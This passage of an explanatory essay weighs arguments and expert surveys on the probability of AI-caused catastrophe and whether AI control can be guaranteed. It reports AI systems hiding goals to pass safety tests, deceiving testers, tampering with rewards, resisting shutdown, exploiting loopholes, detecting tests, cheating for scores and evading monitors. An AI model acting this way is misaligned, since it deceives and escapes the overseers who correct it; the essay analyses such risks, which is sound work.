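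Good test results are harder to interpret. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a system has the wrong goals, and it then passes every safety test. A system with the right goals would certainly have passed. If a system with the wrong goals would have passed only 20% of the time, the 90% should fall to about 64%. If it would have passed 80% of the time, because it could tell that it was being tested, the 90% should fall only to about 88%. MIRI expects a superintelligent system to pass almost always, because hiding its goals until it can win is an obvious strategy. On that assumption, MIRI is right to give little weight to a pass.

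But the same reasoning limits how much MIRI can infer from bad news. *The Problem* cites 2024 experiments in which AI models deceived their testers, including a model that researchers had trained to keep secret instructions. If results like these support the theory, their absence would have counted at least slightly against it. Honest behaviour must therefore be some evidence against the theory, at least in systems too weak to deceive people reliably. Bengio can account for good news more easily, by changing how much weight he gives each of the competing views.

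A numerical example also shows the effect of refuting a step. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *The problem* judged that a takeover would look about three times less likely if developers had three years to work with near-human AGI before it became obviously superintelligent. The comment doesn't give a starting figure, but MIRI's 90% would become 30%. That is too low to justify the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but it is much higher than Bengio needs for his argument, so someone who rejects part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument may well end up agreeing with him.

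### The mechanisms Bengio borrows

The two arguments overlap, because Bengio has to show that a catastrophe is plausible, which he does by describing how one might happen. In his 2024 post, he writes that an AI with the goal of preserving itself would resist being turned off, and might control people or get rid of them to keep them from trying.

He suggests several ways an AI could acquire such a goal. The simplest is that somebody gives it one, perhaps because they value intelligence more than humanity and would welcome rule by AI. Another is reward tampering. Developers train some systems by rewarding good results, and a system that seized control of the reward mechanism could give itself unlimited reward. It would then have a reason to stop people from taking the mechanism back, so it would in effect have a goal of self-preservation that nobody intended.

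Bengio also worries about loopholes. Suppose people give an AI a main goal and a safety specification written in ordinary language. If the AI can easily achieve the goal without violating any interpretation of the specification, there is no problem. Otherwise, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it is likely to find an interpretation that follows the letter of the specification but defeats its purpose. Companies' lawyers do the same with tax and safety laws. Governments respond by amending the laws, but Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to correct a superintelligence's instructions. This concern is close to Yudkowsky's point about the first critical try.

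Bengio is less confident in these mechanisms than Yudkowsky and Soares are. He says dangerous goals "could emerge" as side effects, and he points to experts' disagreement about loss of control as a sign of scientific uncertainty. Yudkowsky and Soares say dangerous goals will emerge unless somebody makes a breakthrough.

The most important difference between the arguments concerns people who deliberately give an AI a dangerous goal. That danger doesn't require training to fail, and it is greatest if training works perfectly and the AI does just what its owner says. Soares leaves misuse out of his 90% estimate because he feels fairly optimistic about it if humanity gets past all the other hurdles. Bengio's argument can therefore hold even if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about training.

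### Could the argument do without any mechanism?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who later worked at OpenAI, provides a way to test this. At a conference in 2019 he noticed how much people's reasons for caring about AI safety varied, and Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, sorted them into six arguments. They run roughly from the most specific to the most general:

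1. **Maximisers.** A superintelligent system will act as if it were maximising some quantity. Nobody can write down a quantity that captures human values, and a system that maximised any other would seize control.
2. **Target loading.** Even if people knew exactly what they wanted, they don't know how to make a system that tries to do it.
3. **Prosaic alignment.** AI built with familiar methods takes over more and more of the economy. Competition punishes anyone who slows down to be careful, and people gradually lose the ability to correct it.
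4. **Human safety.** No person or committee is fit to hold absolute power over the long-term future, even through an AI that carries out their wishes.
5. **Misuse and vulnerabilities.** Obedient AI could still help people to invent terrible weapons, set up a lasting dictatorship or make enormous mistakes.
6. **Large impacts.** AGI will change the world so much that it is worth finding out how to steer the change.

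Ngo credits Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the maximiser argument and notes two objections from other researchers. Eric Drexler and Rohin Shah doubt that it makes sense to think of advanced AI as a maximiser, while Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano doubt that its intelligence will increase suddenly. MIRI now regards target loading, which it calls inner alignment, as the more fundamental problem. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore belongs near the specific end of the list, and critics can identify which of its claims to dispute.

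The large-impacts argument has two versions. The weak one is that AGI will matter at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This involves no mechanism for disaster, but it also gives no particular reason to fear one, since a huge change might be good. Ngo adds the researcher Ben Garfinkel's point that people also need a feasible way to influence the outcome, which they may not have had in the industrial revolution.

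The strong version is that humans control much of the world because of their intelligence, so much more intelligent entities will end up controlling the future unless people find a reliable way to prevent it, which they haven't so far. This is almost the same as the argument from uncertainty, because it contains no theory of training or account of what an AI would want. But it still relies on a causal claim, that greater intelligence brings control.

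So the argument needs some account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, though a very general one is enough. Without one, "nobody can rule it out" would apply equally to countless other inventions whose long-term effects are unknown. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) argues that uncertainty with high stakes warrants caution and research, which he calls an "ultra-minimal argument" for worrying. He asks people who dismiss the danger whether they think the risk is negligible or think everyone should ignore it even if it isn't. That is a fair question, but someone who knew of no way AI could cause a catastrophe could reasonably answer that the risk is negligible.

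Ngo also warns that if the members of a field keep their conclusion while their reasons change, they may be reasoning backwards from it. He considers this only weak evidence against them. He points out that someone in the 1930s could have feared nuclear weapons because of deliberate use, accidents, an unexpectedly large chain reaction, or the effect on politics, and would have been right to worry overall. Still, Bengio's case gets much of its strength from offering several mechanisms, so that others remain if one is refuted, and each has to be plausible in its own right.

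### Carlsmith's estimate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a middle position in a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely it was that AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. An existential catastrophe here means extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. He considered systems that can plan, understand their situation, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion and hacking. He split the question into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

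| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build such systems, at a price they can afford, by 2070 | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that never seek unintended power will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
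| This will go as far as permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That would be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith gives largely the same causes for catastrophe as Yudkowsky and Soares. He too worries that developers will fail to give AI the right goals and that many goals reward gaining power. But he thinks each of these claims may well be false, and his overall probability of catastrophe is similar to those Bengio and Hinton discuss. Bengio's poll of four events has a similar form to Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith's version also shows how much confidence a prediction of near-certain doom requires, since someone would have to be about 98% sure of each of his six premises to get an overall probability above 90%.

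Soares distrusts this way of calculating and has warned of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes almost any conclusion look unlikely by dividing it into many stages and assigning each a modest probability. His own list divides up survival instead, which makes survival look unlikely. A person's estimate can depend a good deal on which list they start from. Carlsmith does avoid the common error of treating connected events as independent, because he makes each probability conditional on the earlier premises.

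### Does ignorance favour disaster?

Soares thinks that most of the possible outcomes are ruin and that humanity survives in only a narrow range of them. People who found his confidence bizarre told him that he seemed to expect catastrophe even though it was the outcome that required events to go one particular way. He replied that they had it the wrong way round.

MIRI makes a similar point in *The Problem* against anyone who takes comfort from not knowing what a superintelligence would do. Not knowing the details doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely, just as a lottery player who can either win or lose doesn't have a 50% chance of winning. MIRI argues that most of the goals an AI could have would be very bad for people. If this is right, Bengio's conclusion is too cautious, because he admits that nobody knows what a superintelligence would want, and that should lead him to expect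 disaster.

The comparison shows that not knowing the outcome is no reason to assume even odds. But a lottery player knows that every ticket has the same chance, while nobody knows whether an AI's possible goals are equally likely. Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals and people could survive only 10 of them. If every goal is equally likely, the chance of survival is 1%. If training makes each of the 10 good goals a hundred times as likely as each of the others, the chance is about 50%. The number of bad goals is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from training.

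The blog post *counting arguments and ai* compares this kind of reasoning to a misuse of the No Free Lunch theorems, mathematical results about optimisation, the search for the best solution to a problem. The theorems show that any two optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. It would be a mistake to conclude that no method is useful, because people use these methods successfully on problems that aren't drawn at random from all possible ones. Developers don't draw an AI's goals at random either, since they train it on human writing and human judgements and throw away versions that behave badly.

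Yudkowsky and Soares answer that training doesn't steer a system's goals well enough for this to help. They may be right, but that is the most disputed step of their mechanism-based argument, and they need it before they can argue that catastrophe is likely because most possible goals would lead to it. Soares's list of things that must go right depends on the same step. He acknowledges that the list assumes "an actual alignment problem to face", under some time pressure. If ordinary training usually produced goals that people could live with, most of the items on the list would be unnecessary. Someone who knew nothing about how training shapes goals would have no grounds for treating all goals as equally likely, and so could not justify a 90% estimate from ignorance alone.

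## How far do experts disagree, and what follows from their disagreement?

In December 2024 the research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%. The mean was 18.3%, pulled up by a minority of very high answers. Both figures are far below the 90% that Soares defends, but the answers varied too much for either figure to represent a shared view.

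### What AI researchers answer

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run this survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. The latest results came out in September 2026 in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that her team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. The team received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake.

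Across the survey's three versions of the question about extinction, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The lower quartile was reportedly 1%. Two researchers' estimates can therefore differ 25-fold without either being unusual.

Because only 10% of the invited researchers responded, the share of all those invited who would answer 10% or more could in principle be anywhere from about 5% to 95%. The true share is unlikely to be near either end, but nobody knows which way the sample leans. Worried people may be more likely to answer such a survey. On the other hand, Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where Grace's team found its names. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, so they predate the incidents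 of 2026.

The 5% median that Bengio cites in his 2024 post comes from the previous survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reported answers collected from 2,778 researchers in 2023. The median on the general question has since doubled to 10%, but opinion probably moved less than that suggests. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the wording, compared with 51% across all wordings a year later. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

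The wording alone had as large an effect as the extra year. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives a 2023 median of 5% overall but 10% on the version that asked about a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. That is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so chance may explain the gap. Naming a cause may also make a disaster seem more likely by making it easier to imagine.

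Researchers' dates for human-level AI also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. If rewording a question can move a forecast by 56 years, there is little reason to make much of the difference between a 5% and a 10% risk of extinction.

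Many researchers are themselves uncertain, so they don't divide neatly into two camps. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. This pattern fits Bengio's description of the field better than a split between believers and deniers would.

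Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. When more than 4,000 AI researchers could answer in their own words in another survey, mentioned in Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two surveys' results are compatible, because someone can put the risk of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something that is already happening. Even in Grace's survey, 83% saw substantial or extreme reason for concern about false information such as deepfakes, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

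The researchers also disagree about what to do. When Grace's team asked which speed of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster than now, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

### Different people, different questions

Groups that study catastrophic risk for a living give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a Summit on Existential Security gave a median estimate of 25% for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They know the arguments well, but many of them chose their work because they found those arguments convincing, so their estimate is weak evidence of what a randomly chosen expert would conclude after the same amount of study.

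Other high figures concern much milder events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk over three rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they gave 18 of 24 types of risk more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The study defined a catastrophe as over a million deaths, over 100 billion US dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single bad hurricane can cost 100 billion dollars. The study is useful for setting priorities among risks, but its 10% refers to a very different kind of outcome from the 10% in Grace's survey.

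The conditions attached to an estimate matter just as much. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several estimates that AI researchers made that autumn. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who agreed with Williams, but gave governments an even chance of acting and thought that action would cut the risk to 10%, would put the overall risk at 40%.

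It is hard to base policy on a p(doom) because the estimate may already take into account the policies a person expects. Someone may give a low figure because they expect governments to step in, and it would be a mistake to cite that figure as a reason for governments not to. With asteroids the problem is manageable, because people can work out the chance of an impact first and then ask how a deflection mission would change it. AI has no such baseline, because people try to make the systems controllable while building them. Bengio's poll avoids the worst of this problem by asking respondents to assume that society makes no relevant changes.

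### A tournament that changed few minds

Experts sometimes disagree only because they haven't heard each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, tested this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, 169 people made forecasts in four stages from June to October. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 were experts in various fields.

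Forecasters can't collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the organisers instead rewarded participants for making arguments that persuaded others, for correctly forecasting intermediate steps such as a small pandemic, and for correctly guessing what other people would guess. Otherwise, the organisers relied on participants to give their honest opinion.

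*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the results. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less. Participants were paid to debate for months, but the organisers reported that "few minds were changed".

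| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

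Some of the differences in the table arise because the questions differed. People could permanently lose control of their future without dying out, so extinction alone is less likely than extinction or disempowerment. The tournament also ended just before ChatGPT came out. But neither wording nor timing explains the gap between superforecasters and AI experts, because both groups answered the same question at the same time.

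In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it to find out why they disagreed so strongly. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's summary, many of the disagreements came from fundamental differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

People who start far apart can reason well from the same evidence and still disagree widely. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and a worried researcher puts it at 20%. Both then learn something that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The sceptic should move to 0.3% and the worried researcher to 43%. Both have responded correctly, but the gap between them has more than doubled in percentage points. To reach even odds, the sceptic would need evidence about 1,000 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't, and nobody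 on either side claims to have such evidence.

Some of the evidence that might narrow the gap is also secret. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a November 2026 report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication because it considered the material proprietary. One sceptic complained that the report was "missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is very worried about the next few years, agreed that people urgently need more concrete evidence.

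### An optimist, a pessimist and three averages

A government that can't settle the disagreement might want to combine the estimates into one, but the result depends heavily on the method. Bengio's formula multiplies the chances of affordable superhuman AI, of misuse or loss of control, and of failed defences. Suppose an optimist puts the chance of affordable superhuman AI at 0.1, of misuse at 0.1, of loss of control at 0.1 and of successful defences at 0.95, while a pessimist puts them at 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. If misuse and loss of control are independent, the optimist's risk is 0.1 × 0.19 × 0.05, or about 0.1%, and the pessimist's is 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.7, or about 47%.

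| Method | Combined risk |
|---|---|
| Work out each person's risk, then take the ordinary (arithmetic) mean | 24% |
| Average the answers to each question, then apply the formula | 10% |
| Work out each person's risk, then take the geometric mean | 2% |

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. It is popular among forecasters because a tenfold change in a low estimate changes it by the same factor as a tenfold change in a high one. Differences among low estimates have little effect on the ordinary mean.

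Bengio asks for the ordinary mean of the final risks, which is the correct choice for a decision-maker who thinks either the pessimist or the optimist may be right. If there is a 50% chance that the pessimist's 47% is accurate and a 50% chance that the optimist's 0.1% is, then by the rules of probability the overall chance of a catastrophe is 24%. Averaging their answers about each event before calculating the final risk ignores that the pessimist is pessimistic about every event.

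The geometric mean doesn't give a consistent set of probabilities. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%. The optimist and the pessimist put the chance of no catastrophe at 99.9% and 53%, and the geometric mean of those is 73%. The two combined probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to only 75%. Forecasters can fix this by taking the geometric mean of the odds instead, which here gives about a 3% chance of catastrophe. The result still depends heavily on very small guesses. If the optimist had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean of the probabilities would fall from 2% to 0.2%, while the ordinary mean would hardly move. Few people could explain why they had chosen 0.1% rather than 0.001%, and *The Extinction Tournament* warns that probabilities this low are hard to interpret.

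Actual forecasts show the effect too. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* averages 163 tournament forecasts of the yearly risk that AI causes human extinction, leaving out any of exactly zero. The ordinary mean is 0.12% a year and the geometric mean is 0.0055%. If the yearly risk stayed the same until 2100, the total risk would be about 9% using the ordinary mean and 0.4% using the geometric mean. A journalist could honestly report either total as the group's view.

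In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates makes the best case for paying attention to the low figure. In arguments such as Carlsmith's, catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, and Bates points out that a single low probability is enough to make the chain unlikely. Someone who is unsure about every step should therefore expect at least one of the probabilities to be low.

A simplified example shows how strong this effect is. Suppose an argument has six steps, and each step has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with even odds and independently of the others. The average for each step is 50%, so the average risk is 0.5 to the sixth power, or 1.6%. But in the typical case three steps are low and three are high, which makes the risk only 0.07%. The average is more than 20 times higher because of a few very bad cases. In one case out of 64, all six steps are high and the risk is 53%, and this case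 alone accounts for over half of the average.

So a world with very low risk can be the most likely one even though the average risk is substantial. Bates is confident about this mechanism, given certain assumptions about the argument's structure, but less confident about the exact numbers in his model. He also expects that "nothing much will change" for the average person interested in AI.

That seems right for deciding whether to take precautions. A person who doesn't know which world they live in has to take the bad ones into account, just as a homeowner insures against fire although the typical house never burns down. Bates's point matters more for research. If most of the danger lies in a few possible worlds, finding out whether we live in one of them would be very valuable. The geometric mean is also reasonable when all the estimates are rough measurements of the same quantity and people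 err by factors rather than by percentage points. But the disagreement between the superforecasters and the AI experts doesn't look like measurement error of this kind.

The ordinary mean also has a weakness, because one extreme answer can dominate it. If 99 people put the risk at 0.1% and one person puts it at 100%, the mean is 1.1%, and about nine tenths of that comes from the one person. Equal weights are therefore hard to defend unless everyone has an equally good reason for their estimate.

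### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a good reason for any estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence, and that people should ask AI forecasters for theirs too. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and none of them works for this risk.

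One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing a class always takes some judgement, and it is harder for unusual events. A Greek exit from the euro in 2015 would have had no precedent, but forecasters could compare it with failed negotiations or with states that had left international agreements. For AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution or accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps anyone judge whether superintelligence is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

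Another way to estimate the risk is to calculate it from a theory. This is possible for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and physics relates the size of an impact to its frequency. Data from nuclear tests help scientists estimate how much dust would darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, researchers have tried to predict when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption were correct, it could not be used to estimate the risk of losing control of AGI.

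That leaves personal judgement as the basis for estimating the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the explanations that tournament participants gave and found speculation that anyone might offer. One example was that an AI might cool the planet because its computers run better in the cold, and wipe out humanity by accident. They think superforecasters' training can't help when there is so little evidence.

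Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that even a good track record isn't a reason to trust someone who can't explain their estimate. Forecaster F always knows and states the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same, except that G never gives a probability below 1%. The true probabilities of the events range evenly from 0 to 1, so G is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and by less than one percentage point. F is the better forecaster, but luck affects their scores far more than G's small errors do. It would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that F would score better. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates rare dangers.

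This conclusion is too strong, because it applies only to someone who looks at nothing but overall scores. An examiner could look just at the events to which G gave 1%. If the true chance of each were one in a million, about 300 of them would be enough to show that 1% was too high, since if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened. But nobody has 300 past events that resemble human extinction caused by AI, so the thought experiment adds less to their case than the lack of a reference class does.

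Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can signal membership. Many forecasters also belong to the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI. One common scoring rule gives forecasters an infinite penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens, which encourages them to err on the high side. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are also reasons why people might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive. They leave those reasons aside because they think that people who want to restrict others' freedom on the basis of high estimates have to justify those estimates.

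### What the numbers are still good for

Forecasters have replied that people who refuse to give a probability still act on one. Someone who calls the risk of extinction "negligible" has also made an estimate, but in a form that nobody can check. Both words and numbers are easy to misread. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, who, while she led the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would apply that label only to people with a figure around a thousand times lower. But because Khan gave a number, everyone could see what she meant and disagree with her.

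Stating beliefs as numbers also helps people find contradictions they might otherwise miss. Someone might put the risk of extinction at one in a million, see a 1% chance of an AI-enabled attack that shuts down a country's power grid, and say that such an attack would raise their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand. These three beliefs can't all be right, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, already ten times their original estimate.

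Forecasts can also be informative about unusual events. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the combined forecast for a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't dispute this, since they accept forecasts about politics and about AI's performance and economic effects. However, wars have happened before, and a forecaster can learn from being wrong about one. Neither is true of human extinction, so the Ukraine forecast is weak evidence that forecasting works for extinction, though it is good evidence that forecasting works in general.

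Bengio regards polls of experts as a signal but not as sufficient by themselves, and his argument needs no more than that. If there is no reference class or theory for estimating the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor maintain, then nobody can justify a figure of either 10% or 0.01%, which is consistent with Bengio's position that nobody knows. Their critique is a much bigger problem for someone who presents 10% as a finding and multiplies it by eight billion lives. They do disagree with Bengio about the burden of proof, which they place on those who want to restrict a technology.

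### How much weight should an outsider give each side?

A reader who can't judge the technical arguments might divide their trust between the optimist and the pessimist from the example above. Even if they give the optimist nine tenths of it, their own estimate should be nearly 5%. To get below 1%, they would have to give the optimist at least 98% of their trust. At most, then, expert disagreement supports the argument from uncertainty by making a very low estimate difficult to defend for anyone who has no special reason to dismiss the worried experts.

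The same reasoning counts against people who are nearly certain of disaster. Someone who puts the risk at 95%, but admits a 10% chance that experts who say 5% are right, should come down to 86%, and much further if they give those experts more weight. Irving puts the risk at 50%, which he connects to the basic debates being unresolved. A person would get the same figure by giving equal weight to experts who say 10% and experts who say 90%. Trusting the lower group three times as much would give 30%, and the disagreement alone doesn't determine which weights to use.

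They can't get the weights by counting experts either, because experts influence one another. If nine researchers adopt the view of a tenth whose judgement they trust, the ten answers in a survey reflect only one independent judgement. Mother Jones describes the people who worry most about AI takeover as a small world, and mentions that Cotra and Christiano, two of its most influential voices, are married to each other. That doesn't make either of them wrong, but hearing the same warning from both is less informative than hearing it from two strangers. Sceptics influence one another too, and published medians give everyone a convenient number to stay close to.

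*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives an extreme example of this. It put Grace's question to 241 language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, from 33 developers. Their typical answer was 10%, the same as the median in the 2024 survey. Letting them reason for longer hardly changed their estimates but widened the range of uncertainty, mostly towards higher risk. Developers train these models on human writing, much of it shared between companies and some of it about AI risk, so the models' agreement probably reflects the human debate rather than 241 further opinions.

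An outsider therefore has to look at the reasons behind the estimates to decide how much to trust each side. Disagreement alone does not call for a government response, since a single person could create disagreement about aliens. The worried AI researchers deserve a hearing for better reasons, including their claim that nobody has a method of keeping a superintelligent system under control. Outsiders can check this claim more directly than anyone's p(doom), by asking what methods exist and how well they work.

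## Is it true that nobody knows how to guarantee control?

The statement that nobody knows how to guarantee control of a superintelligent system could mean three different things:

- Nobody has a method that would do it.
- People may have promising methods, but none comes with a proof or strong statistical evidence that it would work.
- No method is possible.

In his 2024 post, Bengio said that people had neither a method for control nor an assurance of it, but he didn't consider control impossible. In his April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that "we still don't know how to make sure powerful AIs will not harm people". But Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that by January 2026 he was very convinced that people could build AI systems without hidden goals. He recalled that three years earlier he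 had been desperate and had seen no clear way out.

That September, Bengio warned that humanity was "losing control" of the technology, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because a safe design may exist while companies build something else.

If control were impossible, looking for a method would be a waste of time, and the only safe course would be never to build superintelligence. Even Yudkowsky doesn't claim that control is impossible, since he thinks people could solve the problem with enough time and attempts. Stuart Russell comes closer to that claim in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, where he asks how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves and finds it "extraordinarily difficult to come up with a positive answer". That is a reason for pessimism, but the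 lack of an answer so far doesn't prove that none exists.

The claim that nobody has a method of control is too broad if it includes today's systems. Developers control these to a useful degree by rewarding approved answers in training and running monitors that block dangerous requests and outputs. Bengio objects that the monitors are less capable than the systems they watch, so very powerful agents would eventually get past them. The most important question is therefore whether anyone can show that such methods will keep working.

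### What developers could show in 2026

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which summarises the research for policymakers, found that technical safeguards were improving but still had significant limitations. Bengio chairs the report, so it isn't fully independent support for his view, although dozens of other experts contribute to it.

The companies' own documents are a better test, because the companies have an incentive to sound reassuring. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low" in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI reported in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, published the same month, that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than before. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers who read it have caught some of them planning to deceive people. If this reasoning becomes harder to monitor, developers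 lose some of their evidence about what a system is trying to do.

Anthropic's "low" is a judgement about one model in its present use. It may well be correct, but it isn't a proof, and it doesn't apply to a superintelligent system that nobody has built yet.

Tests alone can't easily provide strong assurance. Suppose a system goes through 1,000 independent tests without doing anything dangerous. With 95% confidence, that rules out a failure rate above about 0.3%. If people used the system a million times a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 dangerous actions daily. To rule out a rate above one in a million, testers would need about three million clean tests. This assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use, but some current models can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

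Paul Christiano, who until this year led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, reached a similar conclusion in his November lectures. He argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. According to the summary in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), none of the available fixes "can yet be counted on to work". Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself.

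### The aircraft analogy

The main objection to this argument, most associated with Yann LeCun, is that nobody has ever proved a technology safe before it existed. Early aircraft were extremely dangerous. Engineers made them safe by building them, investigating crashes and correcting the faults, and no theorist could have listed the necessary corrections in advance. If governments had demanded a guarantee of safety before the first flight, aviation would never have developed. On this view, people's inability to guarantee control of superintelligence is unsurprising, and is only weak evidence of how dangerous it will be.

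The objection is right that requiring a guarantee is too strict, since the same requirement would have ruled out aircraft, trains and most medicines. The objection also fits what has happened with AI so far, because developers have released imperfect systems, found faults and corrected many of them.

But, as Bengio and Yudkowsky both point out, people can only learn from a failure that they survive. A plane crash kills the people on one plane, and everyone else can investigate. Bengio accepts that many AI failures will be like this. In his 2025 talk he contrasted a system whose small mistake may kill somebody with a system that intends to get rid of humanity. He fears the second case, which would take many coordinated actions over a long period, perhaps by many AI systems. But a plan with many steps also gives people more opportunities to notice and stop it.

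So the analogy depends on whether people will survive AI's most serious failures. One kind of evidence is whether dangerous behaviour appears in a mild form first. In Christiano's view, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, but they didn't come to see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. People survived the incident and could study it, as LeCun would hope. But it also suggests that the gap between a survivable failure and a much worse one may be smaller than it was in aviation.

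Corrections to AI may also be less lasting than corrections to aircraft. Strengthening a wing doesn't cause it to adapt in ways that hide its cracks, but Christiano reports that when developers penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. If that happened often, each correction would make the next fault harder to find. He also expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two, which would leave less time for corrections than the decades aviation had.

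Some failures might be gradual. Russell describes a loss of control in which people hand over more and more of their work to machines and slowly lose the ability to do it themselves. There would be no single accident to investigate, and people would become less and less able to correct the mistake.

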